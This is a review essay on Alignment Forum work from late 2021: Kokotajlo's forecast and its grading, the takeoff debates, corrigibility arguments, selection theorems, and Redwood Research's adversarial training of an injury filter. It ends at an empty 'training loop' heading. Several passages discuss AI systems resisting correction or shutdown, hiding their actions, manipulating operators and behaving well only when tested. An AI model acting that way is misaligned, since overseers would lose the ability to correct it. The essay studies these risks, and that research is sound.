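# The Alignment Forum in the Second Half of 2021: Forecasts, Theory and a First Experiment

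## Forecasts from 2021 and how they have fared: Kokotajlo's scenario and the takeoff debate

The Alignment Forum is a website where researchers discuss alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Anyone can read it, but only members approved by its moderators can post there directly. Every post also appears on LessWrong, an older discussion site where anyone with an account can comment.

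In mid-2021 the best-known language model was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. It continued whatever text a user typed. ChatGPT was more than a year away. Researchers still cite five works that appeared or began on the forum over the next few months. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, posted a story of the next five years in August. In September John Wentworth proposed a research programme on what he called selection theorems, and Redwood Research, a new nonprofit, announced an experiment in filtering violent text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began publishing a series of debates in November, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released its report "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" in December. Kokotajlo's story and parts of the MIRI debates put dates or probabilities on their claims, so readers can now check many of them.

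### A history written in advance

Kokotajlo (2021) began *What 2026 looks like* by writing the most plausible history of 2022 he could. He then took that history as given and wrote 2023, continuing in the same way to 2026. The result is a scenario forecast, in which each year is a guess conditional on the one before. A forecast this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If each of the five years had an even chance of being broadly right given that the previous one was, all five would be right about 3% of the time. Kokotajlo expected events to diverge from his scenario quickly, and he asked future critics to produce a scenario of their own from 2021, equally detailed and more accurate. He hoped the exercise would reduce vagueness, since a writer who has to fill in every year must keep asking what would really happen next.

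In the story's 2022, the large AI companies have models that take in images as well as text. They fine-tune these models (train them further) to answer questions or hold a conversation, and the chatbots are fun but shallow. In 2023 the biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue covers the cost within a year or so. By 2024 companies have stopped building much bigger models, and the largest training run uses about 5×10^25 arithmetic operations. The United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. The chip shortage eases as new factories open, and public enthusiasm fades.

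The 2025 chapter is mainly about what Kokotajlo called bureaucracies, many model calls arranged to do one task, which developers now call agent frameworks or scaffolds. In the story, companies gain more by running models for longer inside bureaucracies than by making the models larger. They also train such a system to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. In 2026 the same technique finally produces AI assistants that can do economically significant work.

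Much of the 2026 chapter is about politics. Political campaigns, companies and governments use AI to shift opinion, and the internet has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin, each with its own censorship and propaganda. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots and often ask about the chatbots' feelings. The chatbots learn to give whatever answers training rewards. Users are bored by chatbots that flatly deny having feelings, so many chatbots end up talking about pain, pleasure and an unjust status quo.

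### How the scenario has held up

By February 2025 three of the five years were over. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) took 35 claims from those chapters and scored each for correctness and for how hard it had been to foresee.

| Year | Claims | Fully correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
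| All | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

More than half the claims were fully right, and all the wrong ones went beyond expert consensus when Kokotajlo made them. The post gives totals of 8 and 6, but its rows add up to 9 and 7.

However, one person did the scoring in roughly an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was then writing another scenario with Kokotajlo. Many of the claims, such as "the hype is building", are also open to interpretation. The grader listed among the most impressive the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. A year later, Collier (2026) counted the same claim as a miss in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, because companies did train some bigger models in 2024. A second grader could easily have scored several of the 35 differently. The broader pattern, that the technical claims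 did better than the social ones, seems more reliable.

Kokotajlo's own assessment, which he gave Collier in an interview early in 2026, fits that pattern. He thought he had probably been wrong about propaganda. The separate internets never came, although he left open that AI might sway opinion in ways nobody has measured. He had also overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories. Nearly all the new ones were late, and the shortage got worse in the year when his scenario had it easing. He was also wrong about how developers would build agents. He had imagined them training language models on games, but they built practice environments from mathematics, coding and web-research problems. A program called Cicero did play Diplomacy well, but in 2022, and Kokotajlo recalled that it matched human players only while they did not know they were facing a machine.

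Despite these misses, the scenario got the order of events right. It moves from models that predict text to chatbots, then to models that write notes to themselves before answering, then to agents, and it places each step close to its real date. Kokotajlo said he had asked at each point what the obvious next use of the technology would be, and that he was somewhat lucky with the exact years.

The 2026 chapter also does well on its main subject, AI assistants. They work, and more people use them than Kokotajlo forecast. By his account, billions of people talk to chatbots, compared with hundreds of millions in the story. He also correctly forecast a chip shortage, and high-bandwidth memory is especially scarce. The passage on chatbots' feelings is partly right. Companies did start by flatly denying that chatbots had feelings, and several have since moved away from that position, but in different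 directions. Anthropic has written a constitution to shape the character of its Claude models, while OpenAI, as Kokotajlo sees it, presents its model more as a tool. He now thinks he put too much weight on market pressure.

The scenario also makes a more serious error in the opposite direction: it underestimates AI's ability to produce new ideas. In the 2025 chapter, AIs are not smart enough to produce any particularly helpful new ideas, and when one does come up with a good idea about alignment, it is probably luck. That sentence covers only one year and appears in a passage on alignment research, but the 2026 chapter, which describes assistants, games and propaganda, has no AI doing original science either. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports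 in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The 2025 grader had already thought the scenario too cautious about capabilities, and mathematics is now the clearest example.

### From the missing chapter to *AI 2027*

Many readers who found the story plausible did not notice where it was going. In a later comment on his post, Kokotajlo explained that his unfinished draft of 2027 included an AI takeover, with a "singularity" sometime between 2027 and 2029. He had found the takeover difficult to write about and posted the earlier years first. He added that people who expected advanced AI to take another twenty years or more had accepted the story, even though its events, if they happened, would be strong evidence against their forecast.

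Four years later, Kokotajlo and four co-authors took the forecast further in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It uses the same step-by-step method, with many more numbers, to describe a takeoff during 2027. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it; in this scenario, it begins when AI can do all of a company's coding. Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median estimates were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one.

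Numerical predictions can be graded more precisely. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each measured quantity had moved with the pace predicted in the scenario. In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75%, using preliminary data up to July. Results varied widely between predictions. The scenario predicted that by mid-2025 the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, and the overall figure depends on how they weighted the categories. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75% even in February, but they distrusted that method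 because nearly half of those predictions concerned computing power.

Kokotajlo told Collier that the record of *What 2026 looks like* should raise confidence in *AI 2027* by an amount that was "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". The earlier scenario mostly predicts the next uses of a technology that already existed. But *AI 2027* depends on AI taking over AI research, and the forum's best-known writers had been arguing about what would happen then since before either scenario was written.

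### The takeoff debate

The MIRI conversations are chat logs from the autumn of 2021, which MIRI published between November 2021 and March 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, takes part in most of them. He argues with Richard Ngo about how hard alignment is, and the other participants include Paul Christiano of ARC, Ajeya Cotra, Rohin Shah, Beth Barnes and Holden Karnofsky. The series also includes essays, such as *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). The logs are long and digressive, and the participants are at times irritable. They show where two people who had thought about the same question for years could not find a shared standard for judging it.

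The takeoff debate began before the series. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces it to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to transform the world gradually, as farming and industry had. In a 2018 essay called "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano expected a more dramatic change than Hanson did, with growth becoming extremely fast after passing through intermediate speeds. As a test, he predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At growth of 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. A four-year doubling requires about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling 100%. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore look like an economic upheaval to people living through it, and they would have some years of warning.

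Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published a conversation in which Yudkowsky went through that essay line by line. He expected world output to keep growing on trend, at around 5% a year, until everyone abruptly died. He argued that regulation and habit hold back the economic use of AI, so a dangerous system would show up in output last. He mainly objected to the step from "there will be a slightly worse AI first" to "the slightly worse AI will have almost as large an effect". Chimpanzees, he argued, have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. He also pointed to thresholds in the environment. Even a small technical improvement could take an AI from hiding 95% of what it is doing, when it has reason to wait, to hiding everything, when it has reason to act.

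Christiano responded to the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution was never selecting for the ability to build power stations, so that ability could jump when some other trait crossed a threshold. Companies do select for usefulness, so usefulness should rise more evenly. In the log of his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky considered this an argument from ignorance, because Christiano gave a reason why the human case might not apply to AI and then assumed smooth progress without supporting it. Yudkowsky argued that evolution had found a small change that opened up many skills at once, so such changes exist and AI developers might find one.

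A later conversation, *Christiano and Yudkowsky on AI predictions and human intelligence*, comes closer to their underlying disagreement. Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a new program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play, as the kind of jump that shouldn't happen if Christiano was right. Christiano replied that few people had worked on learning from so little play, and that a fourfold gain in one year was not extraordinary after gains of perhaps two and four times in the years before. He claimed that giant leaps are rare where many people are making steady progress, and that many people will be trying where there is a lot of money to make. He agreed that his whole position depends on the assumption that the work leading to world-changing AI will be in the mainstream, with more effort behind it than language models had in 2021. Yudkowsky thought it could equally well come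 from a neglected area.

### The Olympiad forecasts

The two men looked for bets but found very few, since most of their disagreements concern events late in AI development. One bet was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six problems for school students. Christiano (2022) set down the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance to an AI winning a gold medal at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, a figure he had raised after looking at old problems, and a 4% chance to one solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave gold at least a 16% chance.

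Christiano also calculated how much evidence the result would provide. If the event happened, the forecaster who gave it 16% would gain a factor of 16/8 = 2 over Christiano, who gave it 8%. That is one bit of evidence. If it did not happen, Christiano would gain a factor of 92/84, or about 1.1, which is roughly an eighth of a bit.

In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion geometry program together reached the silver-medal standard. Christiano had said beforehand that silver would not surprise him and would earn Yudkowsky no credit. In July 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard, each solving five of the six problems. Willison (2025) reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and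 proofs in ordinary language. Christiano confirmed that he had lost. Both models failed on the hardest problem, so the event he had given a 4% chance did not occur that year.

So Yudkowsky's forecast was better by one bit, though he too had only committed to a probability well below 50%. It is much less clear whether his picture of progress did better. AI reached silver before gold, and the second step may have been smaller than the headlines suggested. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was far beyond anything it had managed. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* calls medals a fickle measure because the score needed for gold depends only on how the human contestants do. A steadily improving system would also cross that threshold at some point,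 so a gold medal doesn't show that progress was sudden.

All this favors Christiano, but his own earlier statements somewhat limit how much he can claim from it. He wrote in 2022 that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that the pace depends more on engineering effort and social facts than on the smooth scaling of models. In the same post he called the bet a weak test of continuity, since few people had worked on theorem proving and there was hardly a trend to break. The steps have also grown since then, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis coming only sixteen months after the gold medals. It is still possible to draw a curve through the yearly results, but the curve is very steep.

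### AI research that speeds itself up

Contest mathematics was a stand-in for something more important, which is how well AI can make further AI progress without human help. Christiano and Yudkowsky discuss this ability in another of the logs. Christiano thought that people could measure it and watch it rise gradually. Yudkowsky expected that progress would suddenly take off once AI reached a certain level, as it did with early humans. In November 2026 METR, an outside group, published something close to such a measurement. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data, staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees.

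METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central figure.

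Several forecasters still changed their views substantially because of it. Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, then interpreted METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The new comparison covers only how much AI speeds up research, so it is compatible with the 75% figure from July, which averages benchmarks, revenue and computing power.

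Christiano's forecast has changed even more. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. World output has not yet doubled within any four-year period, so his 2018 test is still open. On the path he now takes seriously, that doubling would scarcely have time to come first, and the years of economic warning that distinguished his view from Yudkowsky's would shrink to months.

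Other informed people read the same evidence more cautiously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an AI that can replace human researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought Kokotajlo together with the researcher Ege Erdil in late November. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave about 20%, with a median of 2040 for full automation.

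## Arguments and theorems about what capable agents are like

How dangerous a fast takeoff would be depends on what very capable AI systems are like, and especially on whether people could still correct them. Ngo and Yudkowsky debated this in September 2021, in the conversation that opens the MIRI series, with Nate Soares of MIRI as moderator. Yudkowsky's arguments below respond to Ngo's particular doubts, and he asked readers not to treat any of them as his main argument.

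### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky expected that, even if the politics went well, only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years. After that, so many others would have it that somebody would run a system powerful enough to kill everyone. To prevent this, one of the early groups would have to use its own AI to carry out what he called a pivotal act. His usual example was building tiny self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that AI runs on. He did not propose doing this and used it only to indicate how much power such an act would take. He argued that if people could carry out a pivotal act without AI, they could do it now.

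An AI that can plan a pivotal act must be good at consequentialist reasoning, which here means choosing actions by searching for those that bring about a given outcome. A plan that works in the real world has to anticipate obstacles and find ways around them, and its parts must not undo one another. Yudkowsky thought training would probably produce this ability in a general form, because a hard problem contains many smaller ones, and a few patterns that work on all of them are easier to find than a separate trick for each. He argued that a system that could design nanotechnology would by default also be good at outwitting people, just as a system that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, whether or not anybody wanted that.

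The last step is about corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Soares used a laser to explain why Yudkowsky expected powerful planners to lack it. A beam that must hit a small, distant target needs to refocus in fog and redirect itself when it meets a mirror. For an AI's plan, people who try to shut the system down are like fog, and people who try to change its aim are like mirrors. The designers therefore want a plan that overcomes nearly every disturbance but gives way to human correction. Yudkowsky thought this was possible in principle, but only with a mastery of AI design that nobody would have time to acquire. His view rested partly on a workshop where people spent several days trying to describe a system that would let people shut it down without manipulating them into doing so, and none of their designs worked.

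### Ngo's replies

Ngo agreed that an AI of unlimited ability would be very hard to align, but he doubted that people would need one. Humans evolved in harsh, competitive surroundings that rewarded seeking power, and evolution did very little to make them good scientists. Training an AI on mathematics or science reverses that emphasis. He therefore expected AI systems to become far better than people at understanding the world before they became good at taking it over, and he hoped they could make a breakthrough in alignment research before then. Training might also leave out particular abilities. For example, a system that never needed long-term memory during training could reason very well for a few hours but lose track of its reasoning within a week.

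Yudkowsky conceded part of this. He said that if a computer-checkable proof of one hard theorem would save the world, he would switch to that plan at once, because a theorem prover might work using a huge number of shallow patterns and a lot of search. But he knew of no such theorem. Alignment research would require an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in detail, which he considered even more dangerous than designing nanotechnology.

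AI has since proved major theorems without destroying the world. This is compatible with what both men said, so it does little to settle their dispute. The models that prove these theorems, such as Claude, are general-purpose systems that also write software and work as agents, so their success in mathematics is not evidence that narrow training keeps a system narrow.

Ngo also imagined a planner that answers questions about hypothetical situations by writing down the best plan and leaving people to decide whether to carry it out. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be somewhat safer, if anybody could build it. But he argued that a user could describe the actual world as the hypothetical one and get a powerful plan for the actual world. If people cannot check such a plan in detail, it matters little whether they or a machine carry it out. Ngo then asked whether training could at least get the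 system to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people involved. Yudkowsky answered that if a system can design nanotechnology, 1% spent on how to kill its operators would be lethal.

In their next conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky turned to the more basic question of whether "consequentialism" predicts much about real systems. Its mathematical form is expected utility theory, in which an agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, weights that number by the outcome's probability and picks the action with the highest total. Ngo asked which of the theory's predictions had come true. Yudkowsky offered very plain ones: people want some things more than others, and if a regulation stops someone from making money, that person looks for a way around it. He lowered his confidence because he had only two examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection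 and human beings, but he did not abandon the argument.

Ngo was not satisfied, because people easily overrate a theory that fits facts they already know. He also had a precedent in Yudkowsky's lengthy 2008 arguments about AI that improves its own design, since deep learning then produced rapid progress without it. Yudkowsky replied that his claims about self-improvement still held for a later stage, and that something more boring had happened first. This reply supports much of Ngo's case, because a correct argument about powerful planners is a poor guide to the next few years if systems of another kind arrive first and change the situation.

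### Shah's assessment

*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* went over the argument again in November 2021. Rohin Shah agreed that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning and that such reasoning is a major danger, but he was more hopeful than Yudkowsky. He thought partial measures, such as a system that only states plans, might work until AI was powerful enough for a pivotal act, and he expected developers to coordinate to some extent on avoiding the worst risks. He also pointed out that a powerful planner is dangerous only if it aims at something bad, and he saw a real chance that training would give it good enough aims without much special effort.

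Shah described a system that learns from human judgements on tasks where it is too weak to do harm, such as replying to emails. Yudkowsky expected its problem-solving ability to carry over to dangerous tasks but its corrigibility to fail there. Shah asked why he was so sure that only the ability would carry over. He used the car comparison against Yudkowsky, saying nobody would believe that training a robot only on blue cars ensures that it drives red ones badly. If skill generalises beyond the training tasks, he argued, perhaps deference does too. Yudkowsky referred him to the laser and to MIRI's failed attempts.

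Those failures did not convince Shah, because MIRI seemed to have been imposing corrigibility on an agent that already had a goal. He suggested cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent is unsure what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence. Such an agent asks questions and avoids irreversible steps while maximising expected utility. But it stops deferring once it has learned enough, and Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody knows how to set it up so that it ends with the right answer. Shah accepted that the agent would not let people shut it down. Soares added that the design does not help people survive their own mistakes in building the system, which corrigibility is supposed to do.

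Yudkowsky and Soares made the stronger argument in that exchange. However, Shah was claiming only that nobody had shown such systems to be overwhelmingly likely to be unsafe, not that they are safe. The laser analogy makes it plausible that a planner with the wrong goal would resist correction, but it gives no estimate of how often training produces a wrong goal. Shah's summary appeared in a 2022 issue of the Alignment Newsletter on disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists". Both camps were relying mostly on intuition about how often training produces a wrong goal.

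### Wentworth's selection theorems

John Wentworth was trying to put claims of this sort on a mathematical footing. Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, proposed a search for results about which kinds of agent a selection process will favour in a broad class of environments. The process could be natural selection, machine-learning training or competition for profit. He called such a result a selection theorem, and he described a kind of agent by its type signature, which has three parts:

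- Representation: the agent's main components and the mathematical objects that describe them, for instance a utility function for its goals and a probability distribution for its beliefs.
- Interfaces: the inputs and outputs that connect the components with one another and with the environment.
- Embedding: how this abstract description relates to the physical system, such as a brain or a neural network.

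The best-known examples are the coherence theorems. Suppose an agent trades five oranges for two apples, and then two apples for four oranges. It has lost an orange and gained nothing, so some other strategy does strictly better. According to the coherence theorems, an agent that avoids all such losses behaves as if it maximised expected utility. A selection process that weeds out wasteful agents should then leave expected-utility maximisers. The theorems describe an agent using a utility function and a probability distribution, which both take the outcomes of bets as inputs. They concern only what the agent does, so an agent can satisfy them without anything inside it that resembles a utility function.

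They also implicitly assume that the agent interacts with its environment only through well-defined bets, that it has no internal state that affects its choices and, usually, that there is a money-like resource. Traders in financial markets come fairly close to this, but most agents do not. Wentworth's *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, a follow-up from October 2021, points out that people's goals concern things in their own picture of the world, and nobody could set up direct bets on those. In the comments, Wentworth used *E. coli* as a test case. He wanted a theory that explains in what sense a bacterium approximates an expected-utility maximiser and a rock does not.

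Markets violate the assumption about internal state. Economists have found that a market does not in general behave like a single expected-utility maximiser, even though traders cannot easily extract free money from it. A committee of two shows how this can happen. Suppose each member has a veto over the location of the head office, and one prefers Paris while the other prefers Rome. The office stays wherever it already is, which looks like indifference between the cities. Then a slightly better building becomes available in Paris. The committee will take it if the office is already in Paris but not if it is in Rome, whereas an indifferent agent would take it in either case. No single utility function describes this committee. Yet no series of moves can bring it back to where it started with less money, because it never accepts a change that makes either member worse off.

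Wentworth argued that agents with internal state can behave like a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function. He had proved this only for cases without uncertainty, and the version with probabilities was a conjecture. In his debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky had described utility as the only known mathematical structure behind coherent choice. Wentworth's subagents are a second candidate, and he thought they matched human goals surprisingly well.

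Wentworth's Gooder Regulator theorem repairs the Good Regulator theorem of 1970, which was supposed to show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. But a fixed response can be enough to control a simple system. In Wentworth's version, the agent has to store its observations in limited memory before it learns which task it faces, and the possible tasks are varied enough that any fact about the system might matter. The best use of the memory is then to store the probability of each possible state of the system, given the observations. That amounts to a world model, an internal means of predicting what the environment will do. Wentworth called the memory limit somewhat artificial.

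### The Kelly criterion as selection

The Kelly criterion, a rule for gamblers and investors, is the clearest example of selection. It applies to an agent that makes a long series of independent bets and can stake any share of its wealth on each. For example, the agent might have a 60% chance of winning each bet at even money. If it stakes a share *f*, a win multiplies its wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss by 1 − *f*. The logarithm of its wealth therefore grows on average by 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*) per bet, which is highest when *f* is 0.2.

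| Share staked | Expected change in wealth per bet | Expected change in log wealth per bet | Median wealth after 100 bets, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +4% | +0.020 | 7.5 |
| 50% | +10% | −0.034 | 0.03 |

Agents that stake 50% have higher average wealth because a few get very lucky and become immensely rich, while most lose money. An agent that maximised expected wealth would stake everything each time and have nothing left after its first loss. Over a long enough series, the agents that maximise expected log wealth almost certainly come out ahead. The theorem is about which agents end up with the most money, so it holds whether or not anyone ought to care about log wealth.

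### Objections and hopes

Shah had argued before 2021 that coherence theorems alone do not imply goal-directed behaviour. A robot that twitches forever maximises expected utility if its utility function scores exactly that sequence of twitches highest. Ruling this out requires another assumption, for example that the agent values some resource only for what it can get with it. Wentworth agreed that the existing theorems fail for real agents and blamed their hidden assumptions. He wanted new theorems with assumptions that fit the agents evolution and training produce. Shah thought this worth doing, but did not expect anyone to derive an existential catastrophe from intelligence alone.

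Wentworth's follow-up describes theorems he hoped for, particularly on whether evolved agents have separate modules for their world model, goals and search for actions. Natural selection and gradient descent (the usual method for training neural networks) proceed by small steps, so they tend to find designs that still work after small changes, and he expected such designs to be modular. Simulations partly support him, since modular systems evolved in them when the goals varied in a modular way.

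He also gave a calculation, but it seems to support the opposite conclusion. With two parameters, the area of near-optimal settings is proportional to 1/√(*ab* − *c*²), where *a* and *b* measure how sharply performance drops as each parameter changes alone and *c* measures how strongly the parameters interact. More interaction makes this area larger, so broad peaks do not by themselves favour modularity.

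A couple of years later, one reviewer on the forum still valued the programme but had seen little further research and wondered whether it was too hard for the field. Another reviewer of *Selection Theorems* cited the conflict between corrigibility and expected-utility maximisation as an example of what such theorems can establish, but added that the researcher Jessica Taylor had described it to him as more of a "research intuition" than a theorem. The step that Shah questioned had no proof.

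### The theorems of 2025 and 2026

More recently, Richens and colleagues (2025) made progress on world models. They studied agents that pursue many different goals, some with several steps, in a fully observable environment. They measured performance by regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance. They proved that if an agent's regret is low even on its worst goal, an observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices, which means the agent contains a world model. This condition is demanding, because a system that is good at most tasks may still do badly at a few.

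In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) presents his results as selection theorems in Wentworth's sense. He requires low regret only on average and allows agents that choose partly at random. His method makes the agent bet on how often a given action, taken in a given state, will lead to a given next state. The agent must commit at the start to either "at most *k* times in *n* attempts" or "more than *k* times", and then make the attempts. The tester does this for every *k* from 0 to *n*.

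Suppose the true probability is 30% and *n* is 10. A good agent bets on "more than *k*" when *k* is 0, 1 or 2, and on "at most *k*" when *k* is 3 or more. The switching point reveals its estimate. Nayebi's formula gives (3 − ½)/10, or 25%, and the result gets closer to 30% with more attempts.

Agents also make mistakes, and the theorem limits how much these can distort the picture. Averaged over all states, actions and next states, the error in the recovered probabilities is at most

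*t*/√*n* + *δ*/*c* + a term of order 1/*n*.

Here *n* is the number of attempts in each goal, and *δ* is the average regret, as a fraction of the best possible chance of success. Both *t* = √((1 + 2*γ*)/(1 − 2*γ*)) and *c* = 4*γ*/(1 + 2*γ*) depend on a margin *γ* that the analyst chooses between 0 and ½. The margin sets how far a bet's chance of success must be from ½ for the bet to count as clear-cut.

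With *γ* = 0.25, *t* is about 1.73 and *c* about 0.67. For an agent with *δ* = 0.02 and goals of *n* = 10,000 attempts, *t*/√*n* is about 0.017 and *δ*/*c* is 0.03. The average error is therefore at most about 0.05, so a recovered probability of 30% would typically mean a true value between 25% and 35%. Longer goals would reduce only the 0.017, because the 0.03 comes from the agent's mistakes.

When *n* = 1 the bound is trivial, because *t* is at least 1 and no probability can be wrong by more than 1. Single-step goals do not in fact require an agent to have a world model, since a fixed response can be enough. The Good Regulator theorem failed for the same reason.

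If the agent sees only part of its surroundings, we can no longer infer the transition probabilities from its choices, because different hidden situations can look the same. Nayebi proves that low average regret still requires a memory here, one that distinguishes histories with different futures, at least where the tests depend on the difference. Tests that fall into separate blocks also favour modular internal structure, which is close to what Wentworth had hoped to derive. These results depend on the choice of tests, since an agent can have low regret and know nothing about anything the tests don't cover.

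Researchers have also begun to study how training shapes an AI system's motives. *Physics of RL* describes a toy mathematical model of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. A system can earn reward by working out what will be rewarded and doing that, or by behaving well without thinking about reward. The hypothesis is that more diverse training makes reward-seeking reasoning more likely to emerge. In the model, even if this reasoning is rare at first, it dominates after sufficiently diverse training. The rarer it is at first, the more diverse the training must be.

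This hypothesis is more relevant to the dispute between Yudkowsky and Shah than the world-model theorems are, but it rests on a toy model. In Richens and Nayebi's theorems, the tester supplies the goals, and a capable agent is one that achieves whichever goal it is given. Such an agent may be able to predict exactly what would happen if people tried to shut it down. Whether it would try to stop them depends on what goal it is pursuing, which the theorems don't specify. A reward-seeking system would have a reason to resist correction if correction reduced its reward, and to cooperate if cooperating brought it more reward.

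## An experiment: Redwood Research trains a filter against descriptions of injury

Developers might be able to stop a model from ever doing certain things, whatever goals it learns in training. In August 2021, Redwood Research began testing this on a small scale by trying to build a system that would continue any story without ever describing someone getting hurt. Paul Christiano had proposed the project. Most alignment experiments at the time tried to improve a model's average behaviour, but an AI that behaves well on average could still do irreversible damage in a rare failure.

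### Why random testing is not enough

If a model fails on one input in a million, the chance that *n* random tests all come out clean is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about three million. To be 95% confident that failures are rarer than that, a tester therefore needs about three million samples without a failure, and a person has to check every one. Redwood Research, in its first post on the results, put the cost of labelling 30,000 samples at about $10,000, so labelling three million at the same rate would cost about $1 million. A model that only just passed could still fail a hundred times in a hundred million uses.

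The result would also hold only for inputs like the ones in the test. It would provide little evidence about how a model behaves in unusual situations, or about a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. Redwood therefore used adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail, developers add these to the training data, and the cycle repeats.

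### The setup and the choice of injury

In September Buck Shlegeris of Redwood described the plan in *Redwood Research's current project* (2021). A language model reads the start of a story and writes a continuation. A classifier trained on examples that people have labelled then estimates the chance that the continuation describes an injury. If the estimate is too high, the system discards the continuation and generates another. A filter that rejected everything would be safe but useless, so Redwood also required that readers like the filtered text about as much as the unfiltered text.

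Injury was a stand-in for behaviour such as deceiving an AI's creators or killing everyone. Shlegeris imagined that people would have some slow, expensive way to tell whether an output was catastrophic. They would then want a classifier that was cheap to run and never let a catastrophic output through, even if it wrongly rejected many harmless ones. Injury suited this purpose because ordinary people can recognise it, small models can handle it reasonably well, and no simple program can check for it. Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that researchers with an automatic check might be tempted to use it far more often than they could use human judgement in reality.

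Redwood deliberately left out another part of alignment, judging outputs that people cannot easily evaluate. ARC addresses that part in its report on latent knowledge, where it requires methods to work even in the worst case.

Injury was hard to define in fan fiction. Redwood's rules excluded damage to skeletons and robots, so the labellers had to ask about vampires and the Terminator. One reader asked whether hurt feelings or financial losses would count, and a defender of the project answered that the exact definition mattered little as long as people applied it consistently. Another reader got the system to write about a man being buried alive, which the classifier rated as only a few per cent likely to involve injury.

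It was harder to decide what to do when the model did not understand its own text. In one example, priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the continuation implies rather obscurely that some of them succeeded. Shlegeris did not count this as a serious failure, because he was mainly worried about AI doing harm on purpose, and smaller language models continued the story as if nothing bad had happened to Fil. But he said he didn't know exactly where to draw the line, and that it might be better to train the classifier to reject whatever it does not understand.

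One commenter suggested looking inside the model for a general concept of violence and using it to find failures. The commenter argued that if the model had no such concept, it was probably too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from it. Shlegeris replied that this approach would mostly turn up easy cases. The classifier had accepted a sentence in which a parent drops a baby while running, probably because it did not connect dropping a baby with injury at all.

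### The training loop

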